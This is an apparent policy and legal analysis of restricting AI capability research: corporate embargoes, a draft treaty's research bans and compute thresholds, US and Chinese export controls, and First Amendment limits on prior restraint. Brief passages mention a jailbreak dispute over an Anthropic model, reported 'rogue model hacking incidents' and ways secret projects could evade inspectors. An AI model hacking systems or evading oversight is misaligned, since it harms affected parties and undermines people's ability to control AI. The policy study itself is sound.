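| IBBIS access to DNA screening data | Applicants must show identity, affiliation and intended use | Applicant can dispute a refusal | None fixed | Yes, by biosecurity experts |
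| GPT-2 staged release | General concern about misuse | None announced | None at the start; nine months in practice | Partners studied the model, but OpenAI decided |
| DeepMind publication rules | "Strategic" content, with no public definition | None reported | Six months for some papers, none reported for blocked ones | None reported |
| Anthropic's policy on capability research | General aim, without a detailed public test | None announced | None announced | None announced |

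A company that keeps research secret for purely commercial reasons can reasonably say that it owes nobody a paper. Its researchers accepted the rules when they took the job, and firms in other industries keep methods secret without giving reasons. If the company also says the secrecy protects the public, outsiders have a stronger claim to know how it decides what to withhold and whether it follows its own policy.

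Public criteria would help researchers choose their projects. DeepMind's term "strategic" could cover almost any useful result, so a researcher who wants to publish can only guess which topics are safe for her career. A company could define the term by example, as the AEC did with its list of low-risk fields, without revealing any particular method.

An appeal is harder to arrange because the people best able to judge a method often work for the company or its competitors. A retired specialist bound by a confidentiality agreement might be able to hear it. Even an internal appeal would have some value if the people deciding it didn't work on the product that the paper might harm.

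Developers could review each blocked paper every year and publish it by default once another team has released the same method. Without such a rule, managers have little reason to reopen old decisions, and outsiders may spend years and a lot of computing power on work that a company finished long ago.

An outside reviewer could read a company's blocked papers and publish a yearly count, sorted by the reason for blocking each one. Even without the power to overrule the company, the reviewer would give the public more information than it now has about any of the large developers. The Corson panel wanted the government to keep a similar tally of its own restrictions. The count would also give a company that says it withholds research for safety a fairly easy way to support that claim.

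## Proposals to control or prohibit AI capability research

One company's embargo doesn't bind its competitors, so some researchers want governments to agree on limits for every developer. The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop everyone, including countries outside it, from developing artificial superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

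Much of the draft deals with computer chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that chip limits would not last without it. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so inspectors would have to look for clusters about a third as large each year. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, but on this trend that limit would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

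Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the average rate. Another jump like that would give inspectors little warning. An approach other than today's large neural networks might need so few chips that the limits would not affect it.

### Four kinds of restricted research

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

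- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise a model's abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation it needs;
- methods for training a model across scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor, or for evading the agreement's limits on computation;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

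The two kinds of chip research are on the list because inspectors can track AI chips only while few factories can make them. More efficient chips also use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

Research on specific applications is exempt if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

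The words "significantly" and "dramatically" seem to exempt small improvements. But the notes to the article say the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train" or more capable. A ban on only large improvements might affect a few papers a year, while the broader ban would affect a large part of the field. The notes also allow for restrictions on approaches outside machine learning, such as systems modelled on the brain.

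### Controlled and prohibited research

A new international office, the Research Controls division, would sort all restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but the government concerned would have to monitor it and make it available to the division. Nobody could do prohibited research. Governments also could not "assist, encourage, or share" it, a ban that covers funding, teaching, publishing and hosting it. The ban is broad because developers could split a project across borders. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second who operates chips in a third, and all three governments would be responsible under the draft.

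Prohibition is stricter than classification, which lets cleared physicists continue weapons research in secret. Controlled research is closer to an intermediate category, but Article VIII doesn't specify when researchers may publish it or whether they need permission.

The notes suggest that national laws could begin by regulating the publication and funding of research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that explains the rules to researchers, punishes violations and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The notes also suggest considering whether deliberately pursuing superintelligence at humanity's expense should be a crime against humanity. They favour incentives too, and cite a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work.

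Every member country sends a representative to the Research Controls division, which interprets the categories and may change them, including at a researcher's request. The division belongs to a larger technical body, whose director-general can change the categories immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto. A paper that the director-general wrongly restricts might therefore appear only a month late, which is a small harm compared with releasing a dangerous method.

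Article VIII relies on the process in Article III for ordinary changes, but Article III does not list Article VIII among the articles whose technical definitions the body may propose to change.

### Computing thresholds and the whitelist

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use. The times in the table are the draft's own estimates for 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic speed.

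| Operations in the run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance approval, and approved techniques only | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | More than two years |

Further training of a model that predates the agreement has a lower limit of 10^23 operations. The weights of many large models are already public, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they can try to prevent major improvements.

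In the middle band, a developer must submit all its training code and data for review. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist, which the technical body maintains.

The whitelist is necessary because a limit on computation restricts a model's abilities only if training methods stay the same. If methods became three times as efficient, a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as 3 × 10^24 operations do today, about what DeepSeek-V3 took. The list also helps inspectors catch violations, because an unfamiliar technique in the code suggests that someone has done forbidden research.

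The whitelist would also affect publication. Developers would have to read the list to follow it, so adding a technique would presumably disclose it to everyone. If the technical body left a published technique off the list, the technique would still be public, but nobody in a member country could legally use it in a run above 10^22 operations.

### Three hypothetical papers

Suppose a hospital team trains a model to find tumours on scans. A run of 10^20 operations would take less than two hours on 16 H100s. It would need no approval, and the team could publish everything. If a later version needed more than 10^22 operations, the team would have to report the run in advance and use approved techniques, although the technical body could make approval the default for medical technology.

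The case becomes difficult if the team has too few scans and invents a method that helps any model learn from fewer examples. That method might advance general capabilities, so it could fall outside the exemption. The team could then describe its tumour model but perhaps not the training method, and other hospitals would struggle to check the result.

The second paper presents an optimiser, a rule for adjusting a model's learned numbers during training, that halves the computation a training run needs. It is unclear whether this counts as a "dramatic" reduction. If efficiency improves threefold a year, ordinary progress would produce the same saving in seven to eight months. The division would probably prohibit the work anyway, because preventing such reductions is one of the main purposes of the research rules. The team would then have to stop, report its findings to the division and tell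 nobody else. If the division classified the work as controlled instead, the team could continue under monitoring, but developers still couldn't use the optimiser in a run above 10^22 operations until the technical body added it to the whitelist.

The third paper describes an interpretability tool that shows which parts of a network have stopped learning. Safety researchers want to use it to see how a model learns a dangerous skill. A developer could also use it to stop training the finished parts, which might save 30% of the computation.

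Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, and its exemption for specific applications doesn't obviously fit a tool for studying general-purpose models. The team's good intentions would not help either, because the article restricts research based on what it would do. Article IV's exceptions for safety evaluations cover training runs, not publication. Controlled status would probably be the most sensible result. The division might ask the team to publish the tool without mentioning the saving, but readers who learn that part of a network has stopped learning will soon think to stop training that part.

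### What sixteen chips can discover

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100-equivalents with training in mind. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and reaching the forbidden training threshold with them would take two years. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They think inspectors could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding those with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

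Discovering a method often takes fewer chips than the limit allows. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible future limit, but even that limit would leave those experiments unmonitored.

A small group could therefore use chips it legally owns to do banned research without inspectors noticing. It would have trouble using its discovery, because its own cluster is too small for a large run and inspectors check the code on bigger clusters. But if it published the method, someone with a secret data centre or a country outside the agreement could use it. The ban on publication is meant to prevent this, which chip monitoring can't do. The publication ban would be hard to enforce, since anyone can post a file anonymously.

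### Registering plans and reviewing papers

In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher examines how governments could check that researchers obey such a ban. He uses "restricted research" only for banned work, but in the 2025 draft the term covers both controlled and prohibited research. Two of his 28 mechanisms would act on research before it becomes public.

The first is advance registration. Organisations and researchers whose work comes close to banned research would submit their plans to the verification authorities before starting. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also remove an excuse, because anyone caught doing banned research would have either been cleared by mistake or evaded registration. He compares registration to the ethics review of experiments on people, and thinks automation could make it much faster. But he accepts that it is difficult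 to predict what research will lead to. A team might honestly register a project to make small models train more reliably and end up with an optimiser that halves costs.

The second is pre-publication review. The same researchers would submit their results, and the authorities would check them for banned research, perhaps with automated classifiers. Computer scientists who develop their code in public repositories would have to change how they work, because readers can see a method there before any paper exists.

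Scher lists twelve mechanisms for known organisations in rough order of priority. Registration is seventh and pre-publication review eighth, well below automated checks of an organisation's code and full-time auditors on its premises. That order seems right, because someone who intends to break the ban won't submit the evidence for review.

Under the 2025 draft, the technical body also passes everything it receives to both the United States and China, so an American team that submitted its optimiser for review would in effect be giving it to the Chinese government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead, but they accept this because they think superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it. A government that mainly fears a rival would find the arrangement very hard to accept. Scher and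 colleagues' outline of how countries might reach the agreement starts more cautiously. In an early stage, the two governments exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems but leave out weights and algorithms.

A publication ban could make inspectors' work harder. Scher notes that people who ignore a research ban might publish their findings, perhaps for ideological reasons, and that nuclear inspectors already read scientific papers for signs of undeclared work. If publishing were a crime, fewer of these people would publish.

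Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also damage unrelated work by applying the rules badly. He leaves the detailed safeguards to future research.

### How broad the ban would be, and who decides

The difference between Article VIII and its notes is a good reason to worry that the restriction is too broad. Scher and colleagues reply that they hope it can be fairly narrow, with "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if it must be "somewhat broad within AI". They admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and they expect negotiators to settle many details later.

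Their hope looks optimistic for chips. They say that some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips, so a ban on better manufacturing would probably affect phones as well.

In AI, a narrow rule may not achieve its purpose. If officials ignored every improvement below 20%, seven independent improvements of 17% each could still multiply to a factor of three, which is a year of progress on the current trend. This helps explain why the notes propose covering everything, but such a rule would require officials to judge most papers on training methods, including many with no practical effect.

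Politics could also influence the boundary. The United States and China appoint the director-general and can recall him. Either could block restrictions on a field where its own companies lead, or refuse to lift restrictions on research that would help the other. A researcher can ask the division to clarify or change a category, but she has no right of appeal under Article VIII, and only governments can use the agreement's dispute procedure.

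Scher and colleagues see the council's power of review as a safeguard against overzealous officials, and they also suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and transparency. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a real prospect. The veto also protects the two governments better than it protects a scientist whose paper they both dislike.

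### Safety research and secret projects

Restricting safety research would partly defeat the purpose of the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only after years of successful research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). That research could take longer if the division withheld tools like the one in the third paper.

They reply indirectly that a long halt would give safety researchers time they now lack, and they want governments to put more resources into the problem. Existing models would stay in use, so researchers could still study them. But none of this helps the division decide about a paper that serves both purposes.

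Scher and colleagues discuss the problem of secret projects at length. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. With so few people, governments could interview many of them and keep track of their jobs. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and requires countries to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the council.

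This is a reasonable answer for projects that resemble today's AI companies. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on a different approach, with ordinary computers, might escape notice. Counting the experts will also become less useful as software does more of the research. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. A secret project might then need chips and a capable model, but hardly any people who could reveal it. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before such models exist, and say that a later start would require more invasive monitoring.

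### Guarding methods without banning research

A milder option is to let research continue but keep its results from spreading. In Scher's version, developers would secure the methods they already have, and others would be limited to what the open-source community knows, which he thinks might be several months behind the leaders. He expects this to slow a forbidden project at first but not to give lasting assurance, because it can't show that such projects have stopped making discoveries. He accepts that the methods are hard to secure and that foreign governments may already have some of them, though those governments might then keep them secret too.

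Under this approach, a company that found the optimiser could use it without publishing it. That might satisfy a government worried about a rival, but it would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, because the company would still be moving towards superintelligence, and faster than before.

American policy papers from 2026 support parts of this option, but their proposals mostly protect things other than methods. The Institute for Progress wants government agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, wants to use existing law to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than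 a private business decision. On that principle, the government could also tell companies how to guard their unpublished methods.

The institute would like companies to publish more about how AI progress happens. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want a return to the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, data and training. They think most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical findings, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. But they say some breakthroughs may be less suited to publication, particularly where foreign companies lack comparable knowledge, and that some sensitive information should perhaps go only to the US government. They don't want a law forcing companies to disclose the science.

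For the optimiser, this would depend on whether a Chinese laboratory already had something similar, much like the Corson panel's condition about other sources. The company would judge that itself, usually without knowing what its rivals have. It would also have a commercial reason to regard most of its useful methods as breakthroughs.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress has a plan for slowing AI progress that doesn't rely on banning research. Experts would first define which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and at what level. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Because the plan concerns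 how companies use their resources, it would not by itself stop anyone from publishing a paper.

Even guarding research methods has political risks. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take more control of AI because the security risks are real, but fears that control could pass to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrating it. His concern is government control of AI in general, but it also applies to research secrecy. If officials decided which methods companies had to guard, they would learn which ones mattered most, while outside researchers would find it harder to judge the companies or the officials.

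## Export controls and free-speech limits on restraining publication

The American government can already use export control law to make companies keep some methods from foreigners without classifying the methods or banning the research. The law requires a licence before certain goods, software and technical knowledge leave the country. But this requirement mostly does not apply to publication, and a law that restricted publication further would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

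### Controlled in conversation, free in print

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial items and items with both civilian and military uses. BIS lists technology that may need an export licence, depending on its destination, even if the technology isn't secret. A company can use a listed manufacturing process at home and still need permission to send the instructions to a customer in Shanghai.

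The rules also cover conversations inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export". The provision excludes object code, the form of a program that machines run. According to SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory, showing someone plans or explaining them aloud or in writing counts as a release. Officials treat the release as an export to the person's country of nationality, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt.

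Suppose BIS had listed a training method that a company keeps as a trade secret. An engineer might need a licence to explain the method to a colleague on a work visa. If the company posted the method online, she could explain it to anyone without a licence.

This follows from an exclusion for published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, unclassified technology is outside the rules once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Release through libraries, at open conferences or on public websites qualifies. So does sending a manuscript to a journal's foreign reviewers, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. An American author would therefore not normally need the kind of licence that the Dutch government demanded for a bird flu manuscript.

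A second exclusion covers fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The definition in Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* resembles the 1985 directive's and requires that the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Unlike the directive, this exclusion doesn't depend on federal funding, so a company laboratory can qualify if its scientists are free to publish. The State Department's rules on arms exports have a similar exclusion, which a university loses if it accepts restrictions on publication, according to Berkeley Lab. The Commerce rules also exclude what professors teach in courses listed in their catalogues and what appears in open patents, unless an invention secrecy order covers the patent, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published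 Overview*.

Researchers can lose this exclusion because of restrictions other than a sponsor's right to review papers. BIS's examples of security controls on research also include limits on showing results to foreigners before publication and limits on foreigners taking part. A general reminder that the government may classify the work doesn't count as such a control.

Under a note to the rule, the university team that agreed to a sixty-day review could publish the cleared paper without a licence. The note protects authors who volunteer for government review, as long as they follow the review's outcome when they release their work.

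Companies that hold back their own papers can lose the exclusion too. Under a note in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a result becomes subject to the export rules once its developer decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. Material shared through managed access may also lose the exclusion for published information, because approved readers promise not to pass it on. A scheme like the one for the DNA screening data could then need export licences for some foreign applicants if its data were on BIS's control list.

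American export law makes partial publication legally riskier than full publication. It can restrict a conversation between two colleagues even when they are free to publish the same information. This makes sense if the aim is to protect know-how that companies would never publish anyway. But it is counterproductive as a way to limit dangerous papers, because an author can avoid the licence requirement by publishing.

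The export rules place few limits on AI methods, because BIS has mostly listed other technologies. In November 2018 it asked for comments on controlling "emerging" technologies and named neural networks, reinforcement learning and natural language processing as candidates. It did not go on to impose a general control on AI training methods. An unlisted, unpublished method is still subject to the regulations, but an exporter usually needs a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations or certain military uses. BIS does list technology for making advanced chips, so chip research is closer to a category between open and classified work.

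Two exceptions show how officials could extend control to published material. Published encryption software stays under the rules unless it meets certain conditions, which include making the source code public. A posted file for making a gun also stays under the rules if it is ready for a machine tool or 3D printer to use. The gun exception separates principle from technique fairly cleanly, because anyone may still publish an essay on how a gun works. A similar clause for AI could cover ready-to-run code but not papers. It would probably do little to stop a rival laboratory, which could write its own code from a paper.

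### The control on model weights

The Commerce Department first placed the weights of advanced AI models under export controls in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and eighteen close allies. The rule didn't cover published weights.

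On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. The unenforced listing stayed in the regulations until November 2026. As of December 2026, the regulations have no separate listing for model weights.

Better training methods would have weakened this threshold, as they would the draft treaty's limits. With the university team's method, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need half as many and fall below the threshold. Officials could lower the threshold, but they would first need to know about the method. De Mooy (2026) argues more generally in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that computation is a useful screen but doesn't define risk, partly because later training can add abilities with little computation.

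### China's list of AI technologies

China restricts the export of some AI technologies by name. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries revised a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. They added speech recognition and other interactive AI interfaces to the licence-only category, along with technology for recommending content to individual users.

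China added recommendation technology to its export-control list while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The change meant ByteDance would need the Chinese government's approval to include TikTok's recommendation algorithm in a sale. The Chinese rules cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, so a joint project can require a licence even without a sale.

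The catalogue hasn't stopped DeepSeek from publishing its training methods in detail. Those methods don't clearly match the entries on interfaces and recommendations, and the government may see an advantage in letting a leading Chinese company publish. Like the American weights rule, the catalogue has mattered mainly for commercial systems whose owners wanted to keep their methods secret.

### Two models go offline

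In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law in a new way, to control access to two finished models. Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model, on 9 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards.

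Anthropic suspended access for all customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones. According to De Mooy, the shutdown lasted nineteen days, so it would have ended around the beginning of July.

The order fits the ordinary deemed export rule badly, because someone who asks a model questions receives answers, not its weights or source code. Lutnick's letter referred to "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the executive branch broad power to identify technology that needs control. Congress also exempted decisions under that act from most of the usual court review of agency action, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

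### The unpublished testing framework

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed an NSA-led group to develop a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to thirty days before release. The executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or publishing models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the executive order nonetheless created what a mandatory system would need by calling for a government benchmark of dangerous abilities.

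OpenAI soon accepted a request that went beyond testing. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and it said officials had asked for the limit. The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The Center believes the order to Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise describes an involuntary approval system.

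Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and didn't plan to release the details. The Semafor writer thought the secrecy might hide how little a government could yet say about whether a model is safe. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and lists which models it covers among the unanswered questions.

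"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. But two episodes in one month are weak evidence of what would happen to a developer that refused, because neither company refused.

Neither measure regulates research papers or adds paperwork for authors who want to publish them. The June order concerned access to two models, so it didn't stop Anthropic from publishing how it had trained them, and the framework concerns models awaiting release. Both can still affect research. Some of the people who would write Anthropic's papers are foreign employees, and outside scientists could not study Fable 5 while it was offline.

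### Stopping a paper before it appears

A mandatory restriction on publishing papers would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

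Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that disclosure must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher, who see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for AI, treat this as the Court's test, but it comes from a concurring opinion that only one other justice joined. Still, the trial judge in the *Progressive* case also relied on it when he blocked the article on the hydrogen bomb.

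Under any version of the test, the government would struggle to stop the university team's paper. Publishing a troopship's sailing date exposes the ship to attack at once, but publishing the training method does harm only if a rival reads the paper, has enough chips, trains a better model and then misuses it, and each step is uncertain. Mark and Scher conclude that a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence of danger, and wrote in 2025 that no one had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. In 2026, the Center for American Progress cited "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents". Those incidents strengthen the case for restricting models, but they don't show that a particular paper on training would cause another incident.

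A system that reviewed every paper, instead of seeking a court order against one, would need procedural safeguards as well. Mark and Scher draw four from earlier cases on licensing:

- clear standards for approving or refusing;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The draft treaty's Research Controls division would fail this test, because a researcher has no right of appeal under Article VIII. De Mooy asks for much the same protections in the secret testing framework, including a public definition of covered models, a fixed time limit after which release is the default, and written reasons that a developer can challenge. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a blog commentary, calls that framework a prior restraint. A court would first have to decide whether releasing a model is speech and whether the government forced anyone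 to wait.

Courts excuse a licensing scheme from some of these safeguards if it is content-neutral, meaning that it doesn't depend on what people say. Under the test described in The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025), content-neutral rules must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest and leave people other ways to communicate. For example, a limit on how loudly a band may play passes this test. A rule for papers on training methods would single them out by subject, so it would probably face strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

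Mark and Scher think national security can meet even that standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups expert advice, including training in peaceful dispute resolution. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. But the case is a weak precedent for research papers, because the Court stressed that people could still speak independently about the groups. The ban restricted help given to named organisations, whereas an author who posts a paper addresses everyone.

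Congress could instead punish authors after they publish. That would avoid the presumption against prior restraints, although a crime defined by the paper's subject would still face strict scrutiny. The punishment would come too late to protect the method. Mark and Scher add that prosecutors often avoid trials over leaked secrets because proving the case might require revealing more secret material.

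### What *Bernstein* decided

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. According to *Restricting dangerous research*, the State Department told him that he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence to publish the work internationally. He sued in 1995. A federal trial judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for him two to one.

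The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because the system applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. Those objections would apply at least as strongly to a licensing system for AI papers.

The ruling doesn't settle the matter. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion a few months later so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the encryption rules, and a court eventually dismissed the suit, so the case ended without a final decision from an appeals court or the Supreme Court. The panel had also said that much software is not expressive. And the government kept some control over published encryption code, as the exception in today's export rules shows.

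Later courts protected source code but allowed more regulation of what it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is speech but told courts to consider its function when weighing the government's interest. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a magazine's website from posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was partly speech but treated the order as a content-neutral restriction on what the program did.

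The government is most likely to succeed with a rule that allows an AI paper to be published and restricts only the working code. That rule would still have to survive some free-speech scrutiny, and the courts that upheld limits on code were considering programs with narrow uses. A training program can produce a model for medicine or for hacking, so the government would find it harder to specify which function it was targeting.

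### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher conclude that training algorithms are probably protected as speech and weights probably are not. People write and improve algorithms, discuss them in graduate courses and read them as text, but nobody discusses the trillions of numbers in a large model one by one. Mark and Scher see weights as closer to object code, since both are instructions to a machine.

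They misread the Ninth Circuit as having refused protection to object code. The panel expressly left that question open because Snuffle didn't involve any. Nor is a machine-readable format a sufficient reason to deny protection, since the music on a vinyl record is speech even though no listener can read the groove. The better argument for their conclusion is that a record reproduces something a person composed, while weights can produce text that nobody composed or foresaw.

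The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff supervised the analysis, is cautious about it. Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) has the same abstract as the analysis, and a note on it describes the paper as a mentored project outside the institute team's expertise and "a starting point for future work".

TechFreedom, an advocacy group that opposes much technology regulation, takes the opposite view on models in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). It argues that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data, set alignment goals and design safeguards. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection and arrangement of posts as expression. On this view, a ban on releasing model weights would suppress the result of the developer's editorial choices.

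*Moody* doesn't go that far. The Court was considering companies that removed or demoted posts under their own content rules, and it did not address algorithms that respond only to what users do. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a decision left to an AI tool would still express a human choice. A developer that instructs its model to refuse racist jokes might well express such a choice, but it is harder to see what message a developer expresses by choosing an optimiser to save computing time.

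Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues against what he calls the scholarly consensus that it does. In his view, effective safety rules must restrict dangerous outputs directly, well before they cause a catastrophe, and First Amendment protection would threaten those rules. Eugene Volokh, a leading free-speech scholar, replies that the right to free speech belongs partly to listeners, which is why the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda.

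Sunstein (2024) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that although AI isn't human, restrictions on it may raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers or readers. A restriction on a research paper affects both, so the case for protecting the paper holds even if Salib is right about outputs and Mark and Scher are right about weights.

The legal scholar Robert Bork argued in 1971 that the First Amendment protects political speech but not scientific expression. Under that theory, the government could restrict a research paper. Courts haven't adopted his view, so the government can probably restrict a dangerous model more easily than the paper that explains how to build it.

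### Does Congress have to act?

Even a constitutional restriction needs a legal basis, and Mark and Scher cite recent Supreme Court decisions to argue that only Congress can supply it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency that claimed control over AI research under an old statute would probably lose in court.

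They also reject the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to direct companies' output in emergencies, as a basis for a secrecy rule. The Act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, but a secrecy rule would limit access. Just Security, a legal analysis site, similarly argues that the president could not have created mandatory preclearance for models without existing statutory authority or a new law.

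LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* gives a more optimistic view of current law. It also says that a full system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need legislation, but argues that the Defense Production Act and the export rules could achieve some of its goals. The June order supports this reading, since the Commerce Department took two models offline without a new law, though that doesn't prove a court would have upheld the order.

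Mark and Scher's claim that Congress must act is strong for classification but weaker for export controls. A born-secret category for AI would clearly need a statute. But the export-control exclusion for published technology is a regulation, and the Commerce Department has amended it before, most notably in 2020 to keep gun files posted online under control. The department might try to do the same for AI training code or even papers. It would still have to justify any such change under the First Amendment, and a new statute wouldn't remove that obstacle.

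### Conditions on funding and employment

Courts are more tolerant of a restriction when a researcher has agreed to it in return for money or a job. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review, as he had promised to do. The government took his profits, even though it didn't claim in the case that the book contained classified information. The government can require employees with access to secrets to submit their writing for review, a requirement that would almost certainly be unconstitutional if it applied to every author.

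The government has less control over people who accept only its money. In a 2013 case about funding for work against AIDS, the Court held that Congress may decide what a programme pays for but can't use the funding to control what recipients say outside it. An agency could probably require review of the results of research it funds on a training method, but it would have much more trouble requiring review of every paper from the same laboratory, including privately funded ones.

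Even a condition limited to the funded project can fail in court. In 1991 a federal trial judge sided with Stanford University, which had refused a contract clause that let officials block publication of preliminary findings from artificial heart research. He found the standard for blocking them too vague. An AI contract that let officials withhold "sensitive" methods might also be too vague, while a clause naming particular techniques would be more likely to survive a challenge.

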